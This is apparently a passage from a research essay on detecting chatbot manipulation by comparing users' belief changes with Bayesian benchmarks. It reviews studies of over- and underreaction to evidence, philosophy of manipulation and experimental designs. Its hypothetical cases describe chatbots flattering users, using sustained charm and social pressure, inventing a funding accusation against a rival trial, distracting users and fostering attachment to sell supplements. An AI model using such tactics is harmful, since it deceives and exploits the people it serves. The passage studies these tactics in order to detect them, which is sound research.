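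A negative b would mean that the person moves in the wrong direction. Giving the prior too little weight is called base-rate neglect, and it complicates the benchmark because it can look like either over-updating or under-updating. A person with a = 0.5 and b = 1 judges the trial correctly but gives her prior half the weight she should. If she starts at 30%, she goes to 57% and over-updates. If she starts at 70%, she goes to 75% when the trial warranted 82%, so she under-updates. Even a researcher who knows the likelihood ratio can't separate the two weights using one prior and one posterior, so estimating them requires several answers from different starting points.

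### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments on this question, most of which ask people to guess which of two containers a ball or chip came from. He concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias", which means that b in Grether's formula is usually below 1. But in the single-signal experiments of this kind that he covered, the signal was right at least 60% of the time, so its likelihood ratio was at least 1.5. Many things a chatbot says are weaker evidence than that.

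Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, predicted the opposite error for weak evidence. They argued that people can often tell which way a piece of evidence points without knowing how strong it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would treat all evidence as moderately strong, and so overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone with a rough idea would still lean towards a moderate estimate and make smaller errors of the same kind.

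In the simplest version of their model, the average person responds to a log likelihood ratio of size S as if it were

perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 when people can estimate the strength of evidence more precisely. At β = 0, they would respond equally strongly to all evidence. The model assumes that people pay attention to the evidence, know which way it points, make a reasonable estimate of its strength and realize that their estimate may be off. Conversations won't always satisfy these assumptions. A listener may ignore a very weak point, or may not know whether a technical detail counts for or against the claim. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure which way the evidence points to underreact.

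The researchers first tested the prediction with 500 people online. A computer chose one of two decks at random, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed the participant one card from it. The participant then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the card's likelihood ratio from 1.02 to 20 by changing the mix of suits. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards so that the correct answer would be hard to calculate. Everyone started at 50%, where the log prior odds are 0, so base-rate neglect had no effect.

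Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two thirds as strong. They overreacted to cards that were right less than 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8) and underreacted to cards that were right more often. The best-fitting values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. The next table applies the fitted formula to someone who starts at 30%.

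| Likelihood ratio | Weight people give the evidence | Warranted posterior | Predicted posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.3 | 30.4% | 30.9% |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 32.0% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 89.6% | 76.5% |

People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but the underreaction is much easier to see. The overreaction to any one piece of weak evidence is smaller, in percentage points, than the rounding in most people's answers.

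A second card experiment, with another 500 people, gave participants priors of 25%, 33% or 50%. The pattern was the same, with the switch at a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. On average, participants gave these priors nearly full weight, so base-rate neglect doesn't explain the result.

The third experiment used basketball instead of cards. The researchers described a situation in an imaginary professional game to 500 fans, told them each team's chance of winning, and asked for a new probability after each of the next four possessions. A calculator based on past games provided the benchmark. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, and fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight. Fourth-quarter events are much stronger evidence, and fans gave them less than two thirds of their proper weight.

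The fitted values for basketball were k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, which put the switch from giving evidence too much weight to giving it too little at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, these values imply that fans gave the evidence about 32% too little weight, whereas card players gave it 9% too much. So a researcher can't apply the switching point from a card game to conversations about supplements. What counts as moderately strong evidence seems to depend on what people expect in each setting.

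Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in two markets, where nobody knows the true likelihood ratios. They used the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as uncertainty falls. Prices on a betting exchange, covering about 260,000 sporting events, moved too much early in games and too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired, and too little after that. These prices combine many traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk, and other biases can also cause excess movement, so the markets are weaker evidence about individuals than the experiments are. But they suggest the pattern persists when people have a lot of money at stake.

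### Ten weak arguments and one strong one

This ordinary pattern alone can produce a result that a researcher might mistake for a sign of manipulation. Suppose two chatbots talk to people who think there is a 30% chance that the supplement works. One chatbot describes a large trial with a likelihood ratio of 10. The other makes ten weak, independent arguments, each with a ratio of 1.1, and compliments the listener throughout. Assume that the compliments have no effect and that everyone responds to each argument as the card players did.

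| | One strong argument | Ten weak arguments and compliments |
|---|---|---|
| Combined likelihood ratio | 10 | 2.6 |
| Warranted posterior | 81% | 53% |
| Reported posterior | 69% | 65% |
| Reported minus warranted, in log odds | −0.64 | +0.52 |

The same formula produced both results, and the compliments had no effect. A researcher who treated over-updating as evidence of manipulation would still conclude that the chatbot that gave compliments was manipulative and the one that described the trial was not.

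The calculation assumes that people update after each of the ten points. If they consider all ten together, they may move less, since participants in the first card experiment reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. Instead of predicting the ordinary response, it is therefore safer to measure it with a control group that hears the same ten points without the compliments. If that group reaches 65% and the complimented group reaches 75%, the complimented group's excess is 0.99 in log odds, but the compliments account for only 0.48 of it.

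People also differ in how they respond to evidence. In the card experiments, the pattern was stronger among people who had done fewer rounds, felt less certain of their answers or scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) fitted a single model of several updating biases to a laboratory experiment and found all of them, in combinations that varied widely between people. Optimism, pessimism and mistaken beliefs about streaks were among the most important. A participant who over-updates by 0.5 may therefore be typical of the upper half of the control group.

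### Why the direction of the error can change

Evidence usually has several features that affect its strength, and people may notice some and neglect others. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that neglecting a single feature produces the usual pattern of overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence. Neglecting more than one can break this pattern, because insensitivity to one feature can make people too sensitive to another. They may then overreact to both weak and strong evidence. This could easily happen with a clinical trial, whose strength as evidence depends on its size, design and funding as well as the benefit it found. If a chatbot mentions only the benefit, users are unlikely to notice the other features.

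The number of possible answers also affects how people respond to evidence. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, give the example of an asset that is either good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. If the two are equally likely at first, a price rise warrants a 70% probability that the asset is good, but people typically give a lower figure. If there are instead five equally likely types, with chances of 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, a price rise should raise the probability of the best type only from 20% to 28%. Ba and colleagues predicted that people would overreact in this case, because they can't keep all five types in mind and so focus on the one that best fits the news.

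Their experiments, which used bags of coloured balls, supported this prediction. People generally underreacted when there were two possible bags, but most overreacted with three, and overreaction kept increasing up to 11 bags. The choice of question could therefore affect the results of a chatbot study. For example, people may overreact to a conversation when asked "How well does the supplement work?", which has many possible answers, but not when asked "Does it work?", which has two.

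Ba and colleagues also found that people overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to evidence they expected, even with only two bags. The participants who judged ages from photographs did something similar when an AI contradicted an opinion they held strongly. A chatbot that argues against what its users believe may therefore seem more manipulative than one that agrees with them, even if both present equally good evidence.

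People also respond to evidence differently when judging what is true now than when predicting what will happen. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants about imaginary firms that were either good, with average monthly stock growth of 100, or bad, with average growth of 0. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good and, in a separate part of the experiment, predicted its growth in the next month. The two numbers should match, since someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm is good should expect growth of 70.

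| Question | Answers that underreacted | Answers that overreacted |
|---|---|---|
| Is the firm good? | 61% | 24% |
| How much will it grow next month? | 40% | 54% |

Participants seem to have used different shortcuts for the two questions. In 30% of their judgments about the firm, they left their answer at the prior. They did the same in 22% of their growth predictions, but in another 20% they predicted exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if they were certain what type of firm it was. In a further 12%, they repeated the growth they had just seen. Showing participants their own probabilities while they made their predictions hardly reduced the gap.

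People make a judgement about the present when they answer "What is the chance that the supplement works?", but they make a prediction when they answer "How many minutes sooner will you fall asleep next week?" If users of an honest chatbot over-update on the second question, that may only reflect how people make forecasts.

### Irrelevant details

Chatbots surround their arguments with anecdotes and background, much of which has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change beliefs. In the first card experiment, 96% of participants who saw an uninformative card correctly answered 50%. They had all started at 50%, however, so the experiment couldn't have detected a tendency to drift towards 50% after seeing uninformative evidence.

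Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, found this tendency when they put irrelevant details in a story. Participants read about thefts in a small town and judged which of two suspects was guilty. They knew that in each of ten rounds they had a 45% chance of seeing a clue against the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of seeing one against the innocent suspect and a 25% chance of seeing one that favoured neither. A clue against a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and two in a row should raise the probability of that suspect's guilt from 50% to 69%. An irrelevant clue should then leave it at 69%.

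Instead, participants tended to drift back towards 50% after irrelevant clues, even when they had been far from it. Albertazzi and colleagues estimate that participants treated these clues as informative about 12% of the time. The drift was weaker when a second group faced the same problem with coloured balls drawn from urns. It disappeared when a third group read the original story but saw a message saying there was no new clue wherever the first group had seen an irrelevant one. So neither the story nor the lack of news was enough on its own to cause the drift. In a simulation based on these results, people who saw the irrelevant clues needed substantially more evidence before they were confident enough to act.

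In Grether's formula, a drift towards 50% after worthless evidence means that a is below 1. If good arguments have already brought a participant to 80%, irrelevant details would make her under-update, and the chatbot would look less persuasive. But for a sceptic who starts at 20%, the same drift looks like persuasion. If irrelevant details take her to 30%, her implied likelihood ratio is 1.7, although she has heard nothing in favour of the claim.

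Albertazzi and colleagues knew their clues were irrelevant because they had fixed the probabilities. In an ordinary conversation, a seemingly irrelevant detail may indicate how well the speaker knows the subject, so giving it some weight can be reasonable.

### Radiologists with an AI assistant

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI advice too little weight. The 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays from past patients and gave the probability that each patient had various conditions. For some patients, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinions of five chest specialists.

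The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. They moved towards the AI's answers, which improved their accuracy when its predictions were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. Clinical history did improve their diagnoses.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Grether's formula with one weight on the AI's prediction and another on the radiologist's own information. In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, an error the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, an error called signal-dependence neglect.

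These two errors can work in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has an 80% chance of an enlarged heart, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. Given what she has already seen in the X-ray, the proper ratio is only 1.5, so she should move to 86%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence but gives it a weight of 0.6, she moves to 90%. She has neglected the AI, in the researchers' sense, but still over-updated. A low weight in Grether's formula therefore does not guarantee under-updating. A chatbot user who has already read the article that the chatbot summarizes could also over-update despite a low weight.

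Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust is probably not the main reason for the neglect. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists applied Bayes' rule badly or applied it well to a mistaken idea of how the AI works. They compared the radiologists with an outside benchmark, estimated from how often the specialists diagnosed a condition after each combination of answers from the radiologist and the AI. Nobody has comparable data for most claims people discuss with chatbots. Still, the radiologists' results and the cautious way people learned how accurate an AI was in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues are a reason not to assume that AI advice normally causes over-updating.

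### Which error is more dangerous

Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone would not have made the AI harmful, because a radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still gets some benefit from it. von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove a broader result about the adversary described earlier, who offers people bets after they have seen some evidence. In their model, the adversary and the person start with the same prior. The adversary knows which pieces of evidence the person might see, how likely each one is, and what she would believe after seeing it, but not which one she saw. She can take the bet that looks best to her or refuse them all.

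Under their theorem, overreacting to even one possible piece of evidence exposes a person to unlimited expected losses, but she is guaranteed not to lose on average only if she underreacts to every possible piece. The result for overreaction also requires that none of the possible Bayesian posteriors is a mixture of the others. For a claim that is simply true or false, this means there can be only two possible pieces of evidence.

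The sleep trial fits these conditions if its result can only be favourable or unfavourable. Starting from 30%, the warranted posterior is 46% after a favourable result, which has a 39% chance, and 20% after an unfavourable one. The ticket from the earlier example, which pays $100 if the supplement works, is therefore worth at most $46, less than its $60 price. If the participant overreacts to a favourable result and buys it, she loses about $5.40 on average across both possible results.

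Now suppose she underreacts and reports only 38% after a favourable result. If the adversary offers her $42 for a ticket that she would have to pay out on, she mistakenly accepts and loses about $4, because the ticket is worth $46. But she would also have accepted after an unfavourable result, when the ticket is worth only $20, and gained $22. On average she gains $12. A different price wouldn't help the adversary, because her posterior lies between her prior and the Bayesian posterior. Any single bet she accepts by mistake must therefore also have looked good to her before the trial, so it is a good bet on average.

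The theorem in *The Perils of Overreaction* is narrower than the title might suggest. People run out of money, so their losses are limited. A conversation can also contain many possible arguments. If one she didn't hear would have justified 70%, a $60 ticket would have been a good buy after that argument, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the adversary can exploit her. A person can also be vulnerable without generally overreacting. She might usually follow Bayes' rule but occasionally mistake an unfavourable result for a favourable one. Or she might start with the wrong prior, in which case an adversary with the right prior could exploit her even if she updated perfectly, and the benchmark would miss this weakness.

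Even so, over-updating is the more worrying error when the chatbot's controller is also selling something. The theorem also applies to ordinary people more than Benjamin's conclusion would suggest, because participants in the card experiments underreacted to strong evidence but overreacted to weak evidence, so they lacked the protection of always underreacting. A seller's chatbot could exploit this by making many weak points and then offering the supplement.

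Von Beringe and Whitmeyer also cite earlier work in which people who underreact to repeated evidence eventually reach the truth, while those who overreact may not. But *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that people who underreact can fail to take advantage of information, and that more information isn't always better for them than less, although having some never leaves them worse off than having none. The exploitation theorem compares how people do with how they would have done by refusing every bet, not with how they could have done by using the evidence properly. If a chatbot correctly warns someone that the supplement interferes with their heart medicine and they barely react, they are safe from the adversary but may still take the supplement and fall ill.

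## Does a departure from Bayes' rule show that reasoning was bypassed?

Over-updating can harm people whatever causes it, but a researcher who wants to detect manipulation has to know the cause. The hope behind the benchmark is that a belief change of the wrong size reveals an influence that got around the person's reasoning. The argument has four steps:

1. Rational persuasion changes beliefs by giving people evidence.
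2. The evidence in a conversation warrants a change of a definite size.
3. If a person's belief changes by a different amount, something other than the evidence caused the difference.
4. Whatever caused the difference bypassed the person's reasoning.

If manipulation consists of bypassing reasoning, it follows that the chatbot manipulated the person.

The claim about rational persuasion is close to a definition, but it concerns what the persuader offers, not how the listener weighs it. A doctor who describes a trial accurately has persuaded a patient rationally even if the patient thinks a trial with 20 volunteers is as informative as one with 2,000. The argument therefore works only if people who weigh evidence weigh it correctly.

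Evidence warrants a specific change in belief only once someone has supplied the likelihoods. If a panel's likelihood ratios for the sleep trial range from 1.5 to 3, a person who starts at 30% could reasonably end anywhere from 39% to 56%. A report of 70% would then still indicate an error, but a report of 50% would not. Researchers can still use the benchmark to identify errors if they treat it as a range and count only the changes that fall outside it.

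It is a weaker inference that a belief change of the wrong size had a cause other than the evidence. Nobody flattered the participants in the card experiments, but they still over-updated on weak evidence. Evidence alone can therefore cause over-updating if the person misjudges its strength. From the size of the change, a researcher can infer only that the person handled the evidence badly or that something else influenced them, but not which.

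Even if the researcher somehow rules out a mistake about the evidence, the argument still assumes that any other influence on belief bypasses reasoning, and that bypassing reasoning amounts to manipulation. Philosophers have found counterexamples to this account of manipulation, including influences that bypass reasoning without being manipulative and manipulation that doesn't bypass reasoning.

### What it means to bypass reasoning

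An influence literally bypasses reasoning if it works without engaging the person's capacity to deliberate at all. Subliminal advertising would do this if it were as powerful as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this standard would not count charm, guilt trips and gaslighting as manipulation, though they are ordinary examples of it. Many writers therefore use a looser meaning, such as bypassing conscious deliberation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* adopts this reading and argues that it covers both too much and too little.

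Defining bypassed reasoning as a failure to consciously weigh the evidence covers too much, because people accept a great deal on trust. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can eat grapefruit with his medicine, and believes the answer without thinking it over. If the chatbot gets 90% of such questions right, whichever answer is correct, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 9, so his confidence in that answer should rise from 50% to 90%. If it does, his belief has changed by the right amount and nobody has manipulated him, even though he didn't consciously weigh anything.

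*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) argues that such processes are part of reasoning. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards options in their own interest. According to the paper, a well-designed nudge gives reasons to mental mechanisms built to respond to reasons of that kind. On this view, automatic trust in a reliable chatbot is a form of reasoning. The same mechanism can presumably go wrong when a chatbot shows signs of reliability but isn't reliable.

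The looser definition also covers too little, because people can be aware of charm and pressure and deliberate about both. Suppose a chatbot has charmed a woman for weeks and then tells her how happy it would be if she tried the supplement. She puts the chance that the supplement works at 46%, as the trial warrants. She knows the chatbot is being charming, but buys a bottle to please it. Or suppose the chatbot tells her that everyone in her running club takes the supplement and will think she isn't serious if she doesn't. She decides that standing out isn't worth it and buys a bottle. Many philosophers would call both cases manipulation, but her update is perfect by the benchmark because the chatbot changed what she did, not what she believed.

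Pressure can also affect the belief a person reports. If she moves the slider to 60% to please the chatbot, the researcher will see over-updating where there is none. Asking her again in a form the chatbot clearly can't see would help reveal this.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, attacks a broader view, that manipulation must either bypass a person's rational capacities or subvert them. In one of his cases, a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to decline a treatment. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, knowing that she would have insisted on it if he had said that 90% do. The doctor hasn't interfered with her mind, but has exploited a flaw that was already there. The benchmark can detect this kind of influence. A chatbot that says nine users in ten slept better has given the same evidence as one that says one in ten didn't, so if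 their listeners end up with different beliefs, at least one group has departed from Bayes' rule. (The exception is a listener who reasonably takes the choice of words as a hint about what the speaker thinks.)

Gorin concludes that manipulation doesn't even have to subvert reasoning, because manipulators will use good reasons when good reasons work. He imagines someone who gives sound advice for two months so that a later lie will be believed. The victim's trust is reasonable throughout, so a chatbot could manipulate people this way without causing any updating error.

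Some recent theories of manipulation fit the benchmark better than bypassing does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation uses people's rational faculties to make them respond badly to their reasons. A departure from Bayes' rule is a bad response to evidence, so it is at least the kind of effect this view would lead us to look for. Such theories have difficulty saying whether the reasons that count are those a person thinks she has or those that really exist. Researchers face much the same choice between the coherence benchmark and the outside benchmark.

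Renzo's definition also requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally, and a researcher can't establish that from the listener's belief. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* proposes a test that doesn't require a deceiver. An influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and its method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the listener. If a company tries many conversational styles and automatically keeps whichever sells the most supplements, that style is manipulative by this test, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone. A researcher applying the test would have to examine how the company chose the style, since the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and harmless in another.

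A departure from Bayes' rule is a reason to look for a cause. The likely causes depend on whether someone gives too much weight to weak evidence or ignores strong evidence.

### Over-updating on weak evidence

The chatbot's fluency may have impressed the participant who went from 30% to 70% when the sleep trial warranted only 46%. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answer was to be correct, given its explanation. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

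Being influenced by how an answer is worded is sometimes reasonable. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the model's explanations so that their wording matched its confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The length of an explanation, however, was a bad guide in these experiments because it carried no information about accuracy.

Comparing how much people rely on correct and incorrect answers can reveal the effect of presentation. An explanation that helps people judge an answer should make them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations tended to increase reliance on both. They also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. Participants seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality, which may be the best people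 can do when they can't check the content.

Warmth is another possibility. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave each of them three correct and three incorrect answers. To keep the content the same, the researchers had a warm chatbot rewrite a neutral chatbot's answers. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version, even though they could check its answers on the web.

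This is good evidence that manner can affect what people accept, but it doesn't measure over-updating, because participants chose one of four answers and didn't give a probability before and after. It is also unclear how warmth works. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that warmth had no significant effect on either emotional trust or trust in the chatbot's competence, so greater trust may not be the explanation.

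The participant at 70% may instead have trusted the chatbot too much from the start, in which case her large change may follow correctly from a mistaken belief about it. A researcher could ask her before and after the conversation how often she thinks the chatbot is right. If her trust was high beforehand, she already held the mistaken belief. If it rose during a conversation that contained no information about the chatbot's accuracy, something else in the conversation probably raised it.

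Finally, she may have misjudged the strength of the trial, as people often do with weak evidence. The researcher could tell her how often useless supplements get favourable trials and ask for her probability again. If she drops to about 46%, she had probably misjudged the trial. If she accepts the correction but stays at 70%, either her belief rested on something else or she is reluctant to change an answer she has already given. Comparing her answers with those of a second group that hears the correction before giving any posterior would show how much of the failure to revise comes from reluctance.

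Of these explanations, fluency and warmth come closest to bypassing reasoning, because they can change a person's beliefs without her treating them as reasons. Misplaced trust or a misjudgment of how strong the evidence is would be a fault in her reasoning. The chatbot may still be responsible for that fault, for instance if it lied about its own accuracy, but then it has tricked her rather than bypassed her reasoning.

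### Ignoring strong evidence

Now suppose a woman takes the supplement on a chatbot's advice and thinks there is a 70% chance that it works. During a conversation she learns that a large trial found no benefit. This result is ten times as probable if the supplement doesn't work as if it does, so by Bayes' rule her estimate should fall to 19%. She reports 65%. The table gives four explanations for the gap and an observation that would support each.

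| Explanation | Supporting observation |
|---|---|
| The chatbot attacked the source, saying that a rival company had paid for the trial | Before the attack she says the trial is strong evidence, and after it she says it is weak |
| The chatbot distracted her by changing the subject | She can't say what the trial found, and her belief falls when she reads the result on its own |
| She is attached to the chatbot and doesn't want it to be wrong | She accepts an equally good trial of a supplement that the chatbot never recommended |
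| She has good reason to distrust the researchers | She distrusted them before the conversation, and their record shows that she was right |

Of these, distraction comes closest to literally bypassing her reasoning, because she never considers the result of the trial. The researcher would still need to show that the chatbot caused the distraction. People also miss information when they skim leaflets, and a participant rushing to finish the study might have missed the result whatever the chatbot did.

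When a chatbot tells a user that a rival company paid for a trial, it works through her reasoning by giving her a reason to discount the trial. If the accusation is true, she ought to know it, and the benchmark should take it into account. If the chatbot made it up, she has reasoned well from a lie. Both cases can produce the same likelihoods and posteriors, so the researcher has to check whether the accusation is true.

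Some evidence suggests that such attacks work. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check conversations for manipulative cues. Participants were more likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it maligned other people or made participants doubt their environment, but less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting. But clumsy manipulation may well put people off, so a chatbot could have interfered with their reasoning even if their beliefs changed little.

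Attachment is harder to classify. A woman who can't bear to think that her chatbot misled her is protecting something she values, as she might with a friend or a doctor, so her response to the trial is motivated reasoning. Whether she was also manipulated seems to depend on how the attachment arose, particularly on whether the company encouraged it to make its recommendations harder to question.

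Distrust can be a settled habit rather than a response to anything in the conversation. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never thought it necessary to check. What people already thought of chatbots mattered more than the properties of the particular answer. But the researchers measured this general trust only after the task, so the answers people had just seen may have affected it. A study that uses trust to explain a departure from Bayes' rule should measure trust before the task.

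### Giving two groups the same evidence

Testing explanations one at a time is slow, and a researcher may overlook some. A better approach extends the comparison adapted from *BASIL*, in which only one of two groups received compliments. The researcher gives two randomly assigned groups the same evidence by different means and compares their departures from the benchmark. Because assignment is random, both groups should start with similar priors and be equally prone to misjudge evidence.

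Suppose misjudging the trial adds e to everyone's log odds, and the chatbot's delivery adds a further m. The average departure from Bayes' rule is then e in a group that reads a leaflet and e + m in a group that talks to the chatbot. The difference between the groups is m.

For example, suppose everyone starts at 30% and learns about the sleep trial, which warrants an increase to 46%. The leaflet readers report 55% and the chatbot users report 65%. Both groups over-updated, by 0.35 and 0.77 in log-odds, so only the difference, 0.42, counts against the chatbot. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 would have added the same amount.

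The trial's likelihood ratio also cancels because it is the same for both groups. The table shows what happens if the researcher misjudged it.

| True likelihood ratio of the trial | Warranted posterior | Leaflet group's departure | Chatbot group's departure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | +0.35 | +0.77 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 56% | −0.05 | +0.37 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 68% | −0.56 | −0.14 | 0.42 |

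This removes the hardest measurement in the procedure, but the result doesn't show whether the delivery did any harm. In the bottom row, the delivery made a difference of 0.42 even though the chatbot brought people closer to the right answer, since the leaflet readers had badly under-updated. To judge harm, the researcher still needs at least a rough idea of the warranted posterior.

A second pair of groups can supply some of the missing information if they hear about a worthless trial, whose result was equally likely whether or not the supplement worked. If the chatbot users again end up 0.42 above the leaflet readers, the chatbot's delivery pushes people in its direction regardless of how strong the evidence is. If the groups agree about the worthless trial and differ only about the good one, the chatbot has probably helped people see what the good trial showed.

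It is difficult to give two groups the same evidence when only one of them can reply to the AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. But in a conversation, a model can make more arguments than in a short message and can answer the listener's particular objections, so some or all of the advantage may come from better evidence.

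*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content more tightly. Its 43 participants learned about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game, all of which used the same five arguments and supporting facts. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers. The gap was smaller for belief that the behaviour was effective (69% compared with 57%), and the two groups did not differ in intention to act.

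Each of these two groups had only 14 people, so 79% and 29% are 11 people and 4 people. Participants also judged for themselves whether their views had changed, and how important a topic feels isn't a probability. The chatbot could also answer questions, and in one published exchange it asked a participant what they would buy with the money saved by giving up driving. That question adds no fact about public transport, but it may have made the participant think harder about a fact they had already heard.

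Closer attention is a legitimate reason for two groups to differ, so researchers should test what people have understood, not just ask them. In the same study, people who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz the next day.

Rational differences in trust can also explain part of the gap between the groups. Suppose participants correctly believe that the anonymous writers of leaflets invent a favourable trial 20% of the time, whether or not the supplement works, and that the chatbot does so only 5% of the time. The leaflet's report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.55, as in the earlier example of an invented trial, but the same report from the chatbot has a ratio of 1.85. Perfect Bayesians would move from 30% to 40% in the leaflet group and to 44% in the chatbot group, a difference of 0.18 in log odds without any manipulation.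 If the observed difference is 0.42, some of the remaining 0.24 may come from people exaggerating how much more reliable the chatbot is.

The researcher can reduce this problem by vouching for the trial in both groups, so that participants don't have to trust the source that describes it. Another option is to replace the leaflet with a neutral version of the same chatbot, as Yazan and colleagues did. The two sources then differ only in manner, and participants have no reason to think that one has a better record than the other.

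Even then, some people may treat the manner as evidence. A participant might believe that companies that take care over a friendly tone also take care over accuracy. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, this would have been a mistake, because the researchers assigned correct and incorrect answers at random, so warmth had a likelihood ratio of 1. The participants had no way of knowing that. To test whether warmth moved them as a reason or in some other way, a researcher could tell half of them beforehand that the friendly style is unrelated to accuracy. If the effect disappears in that half, it probably came from treating warmth as a reason, though a bad one. If it persists among people who understand and believe the warning, the case for bypassed reasoning is much stronger.

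## Tests that use only the sequence of reported beliefs

Comparing two groups requires two ways of delivering the same evidence, which is hard to arrange for an open conversation. Another kind of test needs only the sequence of beliefs that people report. A single change of mind is rarely enough for such a test, because some pair of likelihoods can justify almost any change. But those likelihoods also imply what the person should have believed if the evidence had come out differently. If people update as Bayesians, changes of mind across many people or many occasions must therefore fit together in a way that a researcher can check.

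### The martingale property

The participant who starts at 30% is about to learn the result of the sleep trial. The result has a 39% chance of being favourable, which would raise her belief to 46%, and a 61% chance of being unfavourable, which would lower it to 20%. The average of these posteriors, weighted by their chances, is 30%, the same as her starting belief.

For any evidence, a Bayesian's average posterior, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is, equals her prior. Multiplying a posterior by the chance of the evidence that leads to it gives the chance that the claim is true and that this evidence appears. Adding these products over all possible evidence gives the chance that the claim is true, which is the prior. Probability theorists call this equality the martingale property. A Bayesian can't expect her belief to rise or fall on average, because if she expected the evidence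 to raise it, she would already have grounds for a higher belief.

One direction of change can still be more likely than the other. Someone who thinks a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe will probably become slightly more confident each day, but a small chance of a large fall in confidence balances the likely small rises.

The simplest test is to check whether people's average change in belief is zero. It can detect a steady drift towards one answer, but someone who overreacts to both good and bad news may still pass.

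### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived a test that is better at finding such errors in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person reports, so it is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty, whatever the signal structure, so if her beliefs move a lot, she should on average become more certain.

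The proof is short. Let p be the belief now and q the belief after the next piece of evidence. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the evidence arrives, the average of q is p, by the martingale property, so the average of the right-hand side is 0. Since this is true for every step, the sum over any number of steps also has an average of 0.

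In the sleep trial, a favourable result produces movement of 0.026 but brings the participant's belief closer to 50%, so her uncertainty rises by 0.039. An unfavourable result produces movement of 0.011 and reduces her uncertainty by 0.052. When the two results are weighted by their probabilities, the average movement and the average reduction in uncertainty are both 0.017.

The right-hand side of the formula is positive when a belief moves in the direction of 50% and negative when it moves away. The test therefore measures whether beliefs move in the direction of 50% more or less often than they should. A step that starts at exactly 50% contributes nothing, however irrational it is.

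### One path and many

Suppose a participant reports 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 during a conversation.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
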